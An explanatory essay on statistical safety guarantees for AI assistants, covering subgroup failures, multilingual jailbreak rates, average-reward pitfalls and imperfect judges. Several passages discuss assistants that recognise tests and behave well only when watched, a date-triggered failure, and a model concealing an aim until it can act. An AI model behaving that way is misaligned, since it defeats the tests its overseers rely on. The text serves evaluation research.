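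Both inequalities give a limit of 100% here, because every prompt with a 2028 date is new. Strictly speaking, so is every prompt with tomorrow's date. Applying a limit calculated from the log to tomorrow's traffic therefore assumes that the assistant will treat a prompt the same way with tomorrow's date as with a date in the log. That assumption is reasonable for nearly all assistants, but it has to be justified by knowledge of how the assistant works or by other tests, because the log contains no prompts with tomorrow's date.

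A tester who thinks of the date can put a later one in the system prompt and rerun the test. Making a test look like real use is harder. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could therefore pass most conventional ones. When the researchers had the model write new replies in real conversations, it classified only 5.1% of them as tests. This is a good reason for the company to draw its prompts from the log.

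The company can still truthfully state, with 95% confidence, that the assistant that fails after 2027 has a failure rate of at most 0.1% on prompts from the log with their original dates, but the certificate places no limit on its failure rate in 2028.

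## Overall failure rates that hide failures in subgroups

Even if traffic never changes, the company's limit of 0.1% may not hold for every kind of prompt. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in different groups of prompts, so a small group can have a high rate without raising the average much. A group that makes up a share π of the traffic and fails at a rate r adds π × r to the overall rate, and the other groups can't add less than zero. If the overall rate is at most ε, then π × r ≤ ε, and so

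r ≤ ε/π

With an ε of 0.1% and a million conversations a day, each counted as one prompt, this gives:

| Group's share of traffic | Prompts per day | Average number in a sample of 3,000 | Highest failure rate the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.3 | 100% |

Looking at the group's own answers in the sample doesn't help much. A group with 1% of traffic supplies about 30 of the 3,000 prompts, and 30 answers without a failure give an upper limit of 9.5% on the group's failure rate.

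Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove the same inequality for conformal prediction in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and whose statements are right 95% of the time. The doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25 if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total. A *marginal guarantee* allows this because it holds only on average over all inputs.

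Some groups of this size matter a great deal. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An assistant with similar users could mishandle every one of these messages and still meet the 0.1% limit. A sample of 3,000 prompts has a 22% chance of including no messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and a 74% chance of including none with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

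Fixing such a problem would also barely change the overall failure rate. An update to GPT-5 raised the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in difficult mental health conversations from 27% to 92%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these test cases don't represent ordinary traffic. Even if they applied to every message suggesting psychosis or mania, the update would have lowered the overall failure rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

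*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* uses Markov's inequality to show that at most a share δ of inputs can have an individual error rate above ε/δ. In the company's case, at most 1% of prompts can have more than a 10% chance of a harmful answer. This bound holds for any distribution, but the company can't tell from it which prompts those are.

### Evidence that failures concentrate

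Researchers in medical imaging call this problem *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, was 0.87 overall. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

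A second model missed only 1.9% of 643 hip fractures, but 10% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 5.9% of the total, so the inequality allowed a miss rate of up to 32% among them. The misses were seriously concentrated in this subgroup, but much less than in the worst case.

Several 2026 studies compare the safety of language models across languages. In one of them, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes jointly tested two openly available models in ten languages, and people checked the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English. On jailbreak tests, the share of acceptable answers fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On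 privacy tests, the share was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. The institutes based these results on a single run and describe them as indicative.

The language in which a model's safeguards fail most often varies by model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, took 315 jailbreak prompts from MultiJail, a dataset that contains each prompt in ten languages. They collected ten answers to every version from 61 configurations (models combined with sampling settings). GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Grok models failed most in English, on 22.0% of prompts, and least in Bengali, on 12.3%. English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, 16 of them Grok. A tester who checked only less common languages would have missed the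 language with the most failures in those 22 configurations. The researchers found that Grok misunderstanding the prompts explained very little of its lower failure rates in other languages.

*IndicSafe* (2026) reports that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement required all 12 verdicts to match, that is a strict standard, because answers that each had an independent 85% chance of being safe would all match on only about 14% of prompts. The paper's other main figure is easier to interpret. The share of answers rated safe differed by more than 17% between languages.

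Language also affects what agents do. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models on harmful requests that involved fetching a web page. On average, the models used the tool for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of those in other languages, and the rate was higher for non-English requests in every model.

All these language studies used harmful or adversarial requests, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The differences between groups are mostly factors of two or three, whereas the inequality allows a factor of 100 for a group with 1% of traffic. But a test with high failure rates can't show a factor that large, because a rate of 22% reaches 100% after rising about 4.5-fold. Much larger factors are possible when failures are rare, such as the 1,200-fold difference for graphic violence in GPT-5.4.

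### Why no test gives a limit for every prompt

Users would like a limit on the failure rate for their own prompt, whatever group it belongs to. A test like the company's can't provide one without further assumptions. An assistant that always fails on one rare prompt but never on any other will almost certainly pass the test, like the assistant that fails only after 2027. So a limit for that prompt that holds for every possible assistant has to be 100%.

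Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove a similar result for methods that predict a range of values. Suppose a method promises, for any distribution, that its interval will contain the true value with 95% probability at almost every possible input. They prove that the method must then usually give infinitely long intervals, except at inputs common enough to occur repeatedly. Vovk's proof runs roughly as follows:

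1. Assume that, for inputs in some region, the method gives intervals of limited length more than 5% of the time.
2. Shrink the region until a training sample will almost certainly contain no examples from it.
3. Change the distribution inside that region only, so that the true values there are spread over a range far wider than the intervals.
4. The training data look almost the same as before, so the method still gives limited intervals more than 5% of the time, and these nearly always miss the true value.
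5. The method therefore breaks its promise for the changed distribution.

For a method that outputs a set of labels, the same argument shows that each possible label must be in the set at least 95% of the time. On average, the set then contains at least 95% of all labels, which makes it useless.

A company can estimate the failure rate for a particular prompt by running it 3,000 times, but it can't do that for every prompt a user might write. It could also assume that similar inputs lead to similar results. Lei and Wasserman show that, under assumptions of this kind, their method's coverage approaches the target at individual inputs as the sample grows. The assumption is doubtful for language models, because many jailbreaks work by rewording a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

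Barber and colleagues asked whether a guarantee would be easier to achieve if it covered every group above a certain size, without anyone having to name the groups, rather than every input. If the aim is an error rate of at most 5% in every group with at least 10% of the population, the simple solution is to reduce the overall error rate to 0.5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution.

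The company therefore needs an overall limit of 0.001% to ensure a limit of 0.1% in every group with at least 1% of traffic. That requires 300,000 answers without a failure instead of 3,000.

### Groups named in advance

Guarantees for groups are much more practical when someone lists the groups before the test, because the tester can then treat each group as a separate distribution with its own sample.

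Vovk compared two ways of setting thresholds for a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With one threshold for all messages, the filter's average error rate over eight runs was 3.6% on legitimate email and 9.1% on spam. With a separate threshold for each, it was just over 5% on both. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 calibration examples.

Groups can also overlap, since one prompt may be in Swahili, about medicine and from a teenager. Barber and colleagues handle this by giving each input the widest interval that any of its groups requires. The list of groups can even be infinite, provided that it has a low enough *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For n examples and groups with a share of at least δ, the method gives useful intervals when the VC dimension is well below δn.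 Once a slightly stricter version of the dimension reaches 2n + 2, listing the groups is no better than the simple solution.

*A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) applies the same idea to a system that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one. A guarantee at every input would make the cheap model nearly useless, because the system could hardly ever use it where its loss exceeded the target. The paper's guarantee instead covers all sufficiently large groups on a list simultaneously, with a chosen confidence. For each input, the system uses the strictest threshold among the groups that contain that input. The theorem includes constants whose values the paper doesn't give, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many examples a real system needs.

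Two related methods are meant to give good predictions in many overlapping groups. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to models that output probabilities. If the company had a multicalibrated monitor that estimated each answer's chance of being harmful, then within every listed group, about 5% of the answers scored at 5% would be harmful, and likewise for other scores. The company could then trust the monitor's scores in each group, but the assistant's failure rates would stay the same. The goal of *multi-group learning* is to find one model whose error in each listed group is close to the lowest error that any model in a reference class achieves on that group. As with agnostic learning, even the best model may make many errors.

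### What a limit for each group costs

To show a failure rate of at most 0.1% in one group, the company needs 3,000 clean answers to prompts from that group. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, the company has to search about 300,000 logged prompts to find that many. But if software can identify the group, for example by detecting the language, the graders only have to check the 3,000 that belong to it. With a million conversations a day, the log contains enough prompts after about seven hours. For a group that makes up 0.01% of traffic, collecting enough takes a month.

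Some groups are hard to identify. OpenAI compares finding mental health emergencies to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If only half of the 3,000 prompts come from the group, the ε/π rule raises the group's limit to 0.2%. The limit doesn't cover members of the group that the software misses.

For 1,000 groups, the union bound raises the requirement from 3,000 clean answers per group to about 9,900, the same as for 1,000 certificates. If the groups don't overlap, that makes 9.9 million answers, which would take one person more than 80 working years to check at one minute each. Overlapping groups reduce the total, because one answer can count toward several of them.

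A company can use fewer prompts, only 3,000 per group, if it makes a single claim that all 1,000 groups have failure rates of at most 0.1%, and makes it only when every test is clean. If any group has a failure rate above 0.1%, that group has less than a 5% chance of a clean test, so the chance that all 1,000 tests are clean is also below 5%. But very few assistants would pass, because even if every group had a failure rate of only 0.001%, the 3 million answers would contain about 30 failures.

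With the union bound, the company can still certify the groups that pass, even if others don't. If every group had a failure rate of 0.01%, about 37% of them would have no failures in 9,900 prompts each.

### Group guarantees for reasoning models

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that saves computation by sending some questions to a fast model instead of one that reasons at length, while limiting the resulting average loss. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, found that losses on particular kinds of questions can be much larger than this average.

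The system gives each question an uncertainty score and uses the fast model if the score is at or below a threshold. In the main experiments, the loss is 1 when the system's answer differs from the reasoning model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The original method uses one threshold for all questions. Huang and colleagues' method, *G-PAC* (Group PAC), chooses a threshold for each group in three steps:

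1. The developer separates the calibration questions by group, such as the subject of a math problem.
2. For each possible threshold, the developer uses the group's own questions to calculate an upper limit on its loss at 95% confidence.
3. The developer picks the highest threshold whose limit is within the target, so that the fast model answers as many of the group's questions as possible.

They compared the two methods over 100 repetitions on three benchmarks: MATH-500 (math problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). These are the results with an uncertainty score computed from the model's token probabilities. The excess is their measure of how far losses within groups went above the target:

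| Benchmark | Target loss | Overall loss, one threshold | Excess in groups, one threshold | Overall loss, G-PAC | Excess in groups, G-PAC | Tokens saved, one threshold | Tokens saved, G-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5% | 3.1% | 1.0 points | 2.8% | 0 | 57% | 43% |
| ZebraLogic | 8% | 6.0% | 10.3 points | 4.2% | 0 | 28% | 11% |
| GPQA | 15% | 11.2% | 0.3 points | 11.6% | 0 | 9% | 14% |

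With one threshold, the overall loss met the target on all three benchmarks, but at least one group on each exceeded it. The gap was largest on ZebraLogic, where the biggest puzzles had high losses. G-PAC removed the excess on all three benchmarks but saved fewer tokens on two of them. In theory, the best grouping never reduces how often the system can use the fast model, because easy groups can have looser thresholds, but in practice each group has fewer calibration questions, so its limit needs a larger margin.

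The guarantee holds for each group separately. MATH-500 has seven subjects, so if the calibrations are independent, the chance that at least one subject exceeds its target could be as high as 30%. The loss also measures only disagreement with the reasoning model, so it is 0 when both models give the same wrong answer.

This method also has a limitation when failures are rare. Huang and colleagues calculate the upper limit by adding a margin to the average loss in the sample, and this margin is proportional to the spread of the losses. If the sample contains no losses, the average and the spread are both zero, so the limit is also zero, however small the sample. They mention other formulas that avoid this, such as Hoeffding's inequality. For a yes-or-no failure, the company could instead use the Clopper-Pearson limit in each group.

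### Groups that nobody has named

Guarantees for listed groups don't cover a group that nobody thought to list. For instance, the data on collapsed lungs had no label for chest drains until researchers added one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. First, an expert can label more detailed categories in advance. This is how they found the problem with subtle hip fractures, but it depends on the expert thinking of the right categories. Second, someone can look for patterns in the model's errors. A radiologist who did this noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. Third, software can sort cases into clusters and compare their error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, clustering hardly separated the groups the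 researchers already knew about.

The company's test produced no errors to examine, so it would have to look for failures elsewhere, for example through red-teaming or user complaints, and then test the model on the groups that those failures suggest.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a further problem with clustering. The clusters usually come from a model's internal representation of its inputs, but training leads the model to discard details that seem irrelevant to its task. If one of these details causes the failures, the representation may not contain enough information to separate the failing cases. Sorting by recorded attributes doesn't help if nobody recorded the relevant one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes CAPRA, a method for finding important subgroups in medical images when such records are missing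 or incomplete.

Huang and colleagues also have a version of their method, C-PAC, for when no groups are supplied. It clusters questions by uncertainty score and chooses a threshold for each cluster. This guarantees a limit on the loss for questions with similar uncertainty scores, but not for biology questions, which may be spread over several clusters and still have a high loss.

Some groups can't be recognized from the prompt alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a request in another that looks harmless on its own. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes about relevant earlier conversations. In its tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, performance on safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by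 52% for harm to others. A tester who samples conversations without their history would not know which prompts belong to this group, and might not recognize a failure.

The ε/π rule applies to every possible group, including those nobody has named. If the company's overall limit is correct, any group that always fails makes up at most 0.1% of traffic, or 1,000 prompts a day. With 300,000 clean answers instead of 3,000, the company could lower that maximum to 10 prompts a day.

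## Average loss and specific behaviors

The company's graders look for one harmful behavior, say dangerous medical advice, and give an answer a loss of 1 only if it shows that behavior. If the assistant also explained how to make explosives in one answer out of ten, those answers would have a loss of 0, and the 0.1% limit would still hold.

A badly chosen loss can also favor a useless model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, so the researchers could count both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A loss that counted only harmful recommendations would give a perfect score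 to a model that never recommended anything, even though doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases.

Wu and colleagues conclude that tests of accuracy can't replace direct measurement of safety. This matters for PAC guarantees because many concern accuracy. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certified a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where software can check the answers. At 95% confidence, the certified minimum accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. One task was writing database queries. A query that returns the wrong data and a query that doesn't run both count as errors, although a user is much more likely to notice the one that doesn't run.

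In training, the model had received a reward of 0 for returning the wrong data and −1 for a malformed query. Zhu and colleagues point out that the certified loss doesn't have to match the training reward. A developer could therefore train a model on a general reward and still certify a limit on dangerous advice, if someone labels which outputs contain it.

### Equal averages, different behavior

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good answer, 0.5 for an unhelpful one and 0 for a dangerous one:

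| | Good answers | Unhelpful answers | Dangerous answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Assistant B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.9 |

Both assistants meet a guarantee that the average reward is at least 0.89. But with a million conversations a day, B gives dangerous advice 100,000 times a day, while A never does.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". They use a separate *cost model* to score how harmful each answer is, and a score above 0 means the answer is unsafe. If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, which looks safe even though the second answer is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model had an average score below 0, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe.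 Further training with a limit on the average score didn't make it safer.

Researchers chose averages because they are easier to work with. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts from the requirement that every possible answer be safe, but because this is hard to guarantee, it limits the expected cost instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a PAC-style guarantee. Its method trains a model on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper limit on the model's average cost. If that limit is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability of returning an unsafe model is at most δ, but "unsafe" here means that the average cost is above a threshold, so a model like the one in Peng and colleagues' experiment could pass.

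The threshold is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues' cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, so a cost of 0 has no fixed meaning. *Safe RLHF* gives 0 a meaning by also training its cost model to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left out this training.

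### From an average to a rate

There is one general way to get from an average score to the rate of a behavior, and it is Markov's inequality. If a severity score is never negative, then for any level t above 0,

share of outputs with severity t or more ≤ average severity / t

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1 and averages at most 0.001. Then at most 0.2% of outputs can have a severity of 0.5 or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.001 even if every other output scored 0.

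Markov's inequality is useful here only if the average loss is far below t. For assistants A and B, the average shortfall from a perfect reward is 0.1, and a dangerous answer has a shortfall of 1. The inequality allows up to 10% dangerous answers, which is B's actual rate. If the reward model took off only 0.1 for a dangerous answer and the average were still 0.1, the limit would be 100%.

Markov's inequality also fails when scores can be negative, as with the costs of −10 and 5. Peng and colleagues' training method counts negative costs as 0, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The average in their example is then 2.5, and the inequality correctly implies that at most half of the answers have a cost of 5 or more.

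When the individual scores are available, counting the severe outputs is better than applying Markov's inequality to the average. Suppose each of 3,000 answers gets a severity of 0.01. Even if the true average is exactly 0.01, Markov's inequality shows only that at most 2% of answers have a severity of 0.5 or more. None of the 3,000 answers reached that level, so the zero-failure bound gives a limit of 0.1%. Markov's inequality is mainly useful when a developer has published only an average.

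### A bound for training from human feedback

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound for models that have gone through RLHF. Such training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. The bound limits the difference between the value of this objective that developers measure, using the reward model, and the value it would have with the reward that people actually intend. It adds up three errors:

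1. The *sampling error* comes from testing a limited number of prompts and answers.
2. The *reward shift error* comes from using the reward model on answers unlike the ones it learned from.
3. The *KL clipping error* comes from cutting off extreme values of the penalty, which developers do to keep training stable.

For n prompts with K answers each, the sampling error is at most

(1 + 2βτ) × ( √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK) )

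where β is the weight of the penalty and τ is the level at which developers cut it off. With β = 0.1, τ = 5 and one answer to each of 3,000 prompts, this comes to 0.11 at 95% confidence, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The reward shift error is at most C√L. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it learned from, and C measures how far the new model's answers have moved from that data. If the new model's answers are on average nine times as common as they were in the old data, C is 3, and a typical reward error of 0.1 can grow to 0.3. More test prompts reduce only the sampling error, so the reward shift can easily account for most of the total error. Tang and colleagues note that developers usually can't observe L, because people only say which of two answers they prefer. The bound shows where errors come from, but a company would struggle to use it to certify a model.

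Even if all three errors were zero, the company would know only an average. If the objective is at least 0.9, the average reward is also at least 0.9, because the penalty can only lower the objective. Assistants A and B both meet this bound. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) bounds a similar objective by analyzing how much the trained model depends on its particular training sample, so its guarantee also covers only an average.

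### Losses relative to another model

*PAC Reasoning*, the method that Huang and colleagues extended to groups of questions, limits the loss from using a fast mode in place of a slow one that reasons at length. The fast mode answers every question first. If the answer's uncertainty score (for example, 1 minus the average probability of its tokens) reaches the threshold, the slow mode answers instead.

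Before seeing the calibration data, the developer lists candidate thresholds from most to least cautious. The developer then checks them in order, stops at the first one whose upper limit on the loss exceeds the target, and uses the one before it. This can produce a bad threshold, meaning one whose true average loss exceeds the target, only if the first bad candidate on the list has a true average loss above its upper limit. The chance of that is at most 5%, so the method doesn't need a union bound over all the candidates.

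For questions with a known answer, the loss is 1 when the slow mode is right and the system's answer is wrong. These are the results with two small Qwen3 models over 100 random splits of the data:

| Benchmark | Target loss | Average loss | Questions sent to the slow mode | Tokens saved | Runs within the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3% | 2.1% | 21.5% | 37.6% | 89 of 100 |
| ZebraLogic | 8% | 6.2% | 22.5% | 23.1% | 85 of 100 |

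At 95% confidence, one might expect about 95 runs to fall within the target. Some of the misses may be noise, because each run had only 200 or 500 test questions. But the limits were also too low. The developer redraws questions at random from the calibration set, and the formula accounts for chance in the redrawing but not for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. With the paper's settings, the two sources of error are about equal, so the margin should be about 1.4 times as wide. In a simulation with rare losses, 500 examples and no redrawing, the formula led to a bad threshold 11.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for an exact binomial limit.

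Even a correct limit would only cover how much worse the system is than its slow mode. In a ZebraLogic experiment, the average loss was 7.1%, below the 9% target, but the system got 15.8% of the puzzles wrong. The slow mode also got the other 8.7% wrong, so the loss on those puzzles was 0.

In *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state that the system's error is at most its loss relative to the slow mode plus the slow mode's own error. Their version adjusts the threshold during live use and occasionally sends easy-looking questions to the slow mode as a check. They justify using relative loss by arguing that users have already chosen to trust the slow mode and that correct answers are rarely available in live use. This is reasonable for a method meant to save computation, but for safety the company would need to test the slow mode separately. If the slow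 mode gives dangerous advice on 2% of prompts and the system adds at most 0.1 percentage points, the total can be as high as 2.1%.

### Which safety properties are expected losses

How often an assistant gives a certain kind of advice is an expected loss, because a grader can tell from one answer whether it contains the advice. Some properties that can only be judged from more than one answer can also be written as expected losses. Wu and colleagues rewrote each medical case in ten ways that shouldn't have changed the recommendations, and every model tested did worse on the rewritten cases. A tester could draw pairs of equivalent cases and set the loss to 1 when the recommendations differ. Other safety properties can't be written as an expected loss, whatever loss is chosen.

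"The assistant never gives this advice" is a claim about the largest possible loss, which an average doesn't determine. The average loss can be one in a billion even if the loss on some prompt is 1. The closest claim about expected loss is that it is exactly 0. But no finite test can show that without further assumptions, and even an expected loss of 0 wouldn't cover prompts that the test distribution can't produce. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that learn by acting. It guarantees with high probability that the expected total cost of a run stays within a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that each run does.

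"The assistant would not give this advice if circumstances changed" is a claim about a disposition. The assistant that fails only after 2027 lacks this disposition, but on the log it gives the same answers as a perfectly safe one. The two have equal expected loss on the log under every loss function, because loss is calculated only from the answers they actually give.

Testers can sample the circumstances. To find out what the assistant would do with access to patients' records, they can give it 3,000 different sets of records. If it never gives the advice, its failure rate in that situation is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This works well for circumstances that someone can name and reproduce, and because the assistant is software, testers can reset it and try again as often as they like. But the result is still an average, so it can hide a high failure rate in one kind of circumstance.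 Some circumstances are also hard to stage. To find out what the assistant would do when nobody checks its answers, testers have to check them, and can only try to make it look as if nobody will.

The claim "the assistant has no aim that would lead it to do this" is even harder to infer from an expected loss. Two assistants that give the same good advice have the same loss, even if one is trying to help and the other is trying to keep its developer's trust until it can do something else. A high failure rate doesn't show that an assistant has such an aim either. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, which a model can make without any aim to cause harm.

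In principle, testing dispositions is enough, because an aim is dangerous only if it changes behavior in some circumstances. But the tests must sample the circumstances in which the aim would matter, and an assistant that waits for a good opportunity would misbehave only when it judged that it wasn't being tested. A tester with access to the assistant's internal workings could instead use a detector for such aims and set the loss to 1 whenever it gives a positive result. The guarantee would then limit how often the detector gives a positive result. It wouldn't cover how well the detector works, so a low rate wouldn't by itself show that the assistant lacks the aim.

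## Guarantees that depend on who labels the failures

Every count of failures, including the company's, depends on how accurately failures are detected. The company's graders labeled 3,000 answers and reported no harm. This shows, with 95% confidence, that these graders would report harm in at most 0.1% of the assistant's answers. The true rate of harm could be higher if the graders miss harmful answers, and testing more prompts doesn't make the graders more accurate.

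### Correcting the reported rate

A judge, whether a person or a model, can make two kinds of mistake. The *miss rate* is the share of real failures that the judge labels as acceptable. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable answers that it labels as failures. Its reports are a mixture of failures it caught and false alarms:

reported rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

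Solving this for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues applied it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* to a survey in East Africa where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, a similar test had missed 13 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from measuring the false-positive rate on only 32 people.

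If the company only wants an upper limit, it can ignore false alarms, because they never lower the reported rate. That leaves

true rate ≤ reported rate / (1 − miss rate)

If the graders miss half of all failures, the company's limit rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and it needs 6,000 clean answers instead of 3,000 to get back to 0.1%. If they miss 90%, the limit is 1%.

More prompts can make up for a miss rate of 50% or even 90%, but not for one of 100%. Graders who recognize dangerous doses but know nothing about drug interactions would report no harm even after 3 billion prompts, even if a fifth of the answers recommended a dangerous combination of drugs. An average miss rate can hide this problem, because it would look very low if nearly all the failures used to measure it were about doses.

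### Adding the judge's error rate

Often the only available figure is how frequently the judge is wrong overall. Every real failure is either one that the judge reports or one that it gets wrong, so

true failure rate ≤ reported rate + rate at which the judge is wrong

The best certificate that Lamb and colleagues computed for a safety judge on BeaverTails bounds its error rate at about 17%. If that certificate applied to the company's judge and traffic, the company could add it to the 0.1% bound on reported failures and claim a failure rate of at most 17.1%. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the union bound gives 90% confidence in their sum. Even a billion answers with no reported failures would lower the total only to about 17%.

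*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that no better rule is possible from a judge's overall error rate alone. A judge that labels every answer as harmless reports no failures and is wrong exactly as often as the assistant fails. If the assistant fails on 17% of prompts, the judge's error rate is also 17%, and the rule gives the true failure rate.

But if the assistant fails on only 0.1% of prompts, the same judge is right 99.9% of the time while missing every failure. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge can catch rare failures. The overall error rate can also make a judge look worse at catching failures than it is, because it includes false alarms. The company needs the miss rate, which it can measure only on real failures.

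Real failures are hard to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses at most 10% of them, the company needs about 29, and the judge must catch them all. If 0.1% of answers are failures, people would have to read about 29,000 randomly chosen answers to find that many. Reading those answers would already give the company an upper limit of about 0.14% on the failure rate, so it wouldn't need the judge.

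Testers can instead collect failures from red-teaming or from older models. This takes far fewer labels, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the error rates measured on those failures must then hold for the new population, and with language models they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to the same biology questions. Fiedler scored the judge as 1 minus its miss rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, a correction that applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

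### How often judges miss failures

Even human labels in well-known benchmarks contain errors. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. The figure was about 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs.

More recent studies have compared language-model judges with people. *SARSteer* (2025) did so for models that accept audio, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) for agents with and without a long-term memory. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labeled 270 responses. The last column here shows what the company's 0.1% would become if its judge had the same miss rate:

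| Study | Real failures missed | Acceptable answers flagged | Overall error rate | Company's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 43 of 314 (14%) | 9.2% | 0.10% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4.6% | 0.11% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) | 13.3% | 0.10% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 13.3% | 0.12% |

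The last two judges have the same overall error rate, but one misses about twelve times the share of failures that the other does. Published miss rates can also have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 missed failures divided by all 270 responses rather than by the number of failures. This makes little difference when most responses are failures, but a judge that missed all three failures among 3,000 answers would get a rate of 0.1% instead of 100%.

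Miss rates can be much higher when the prompts are harmless, as most of the company's are. On such prompts, the judges in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) missed 42% of the harmful outputs. But even that rate would raise the company's limit to only 0.17%, if the figure is reliable and applies to its traffic.

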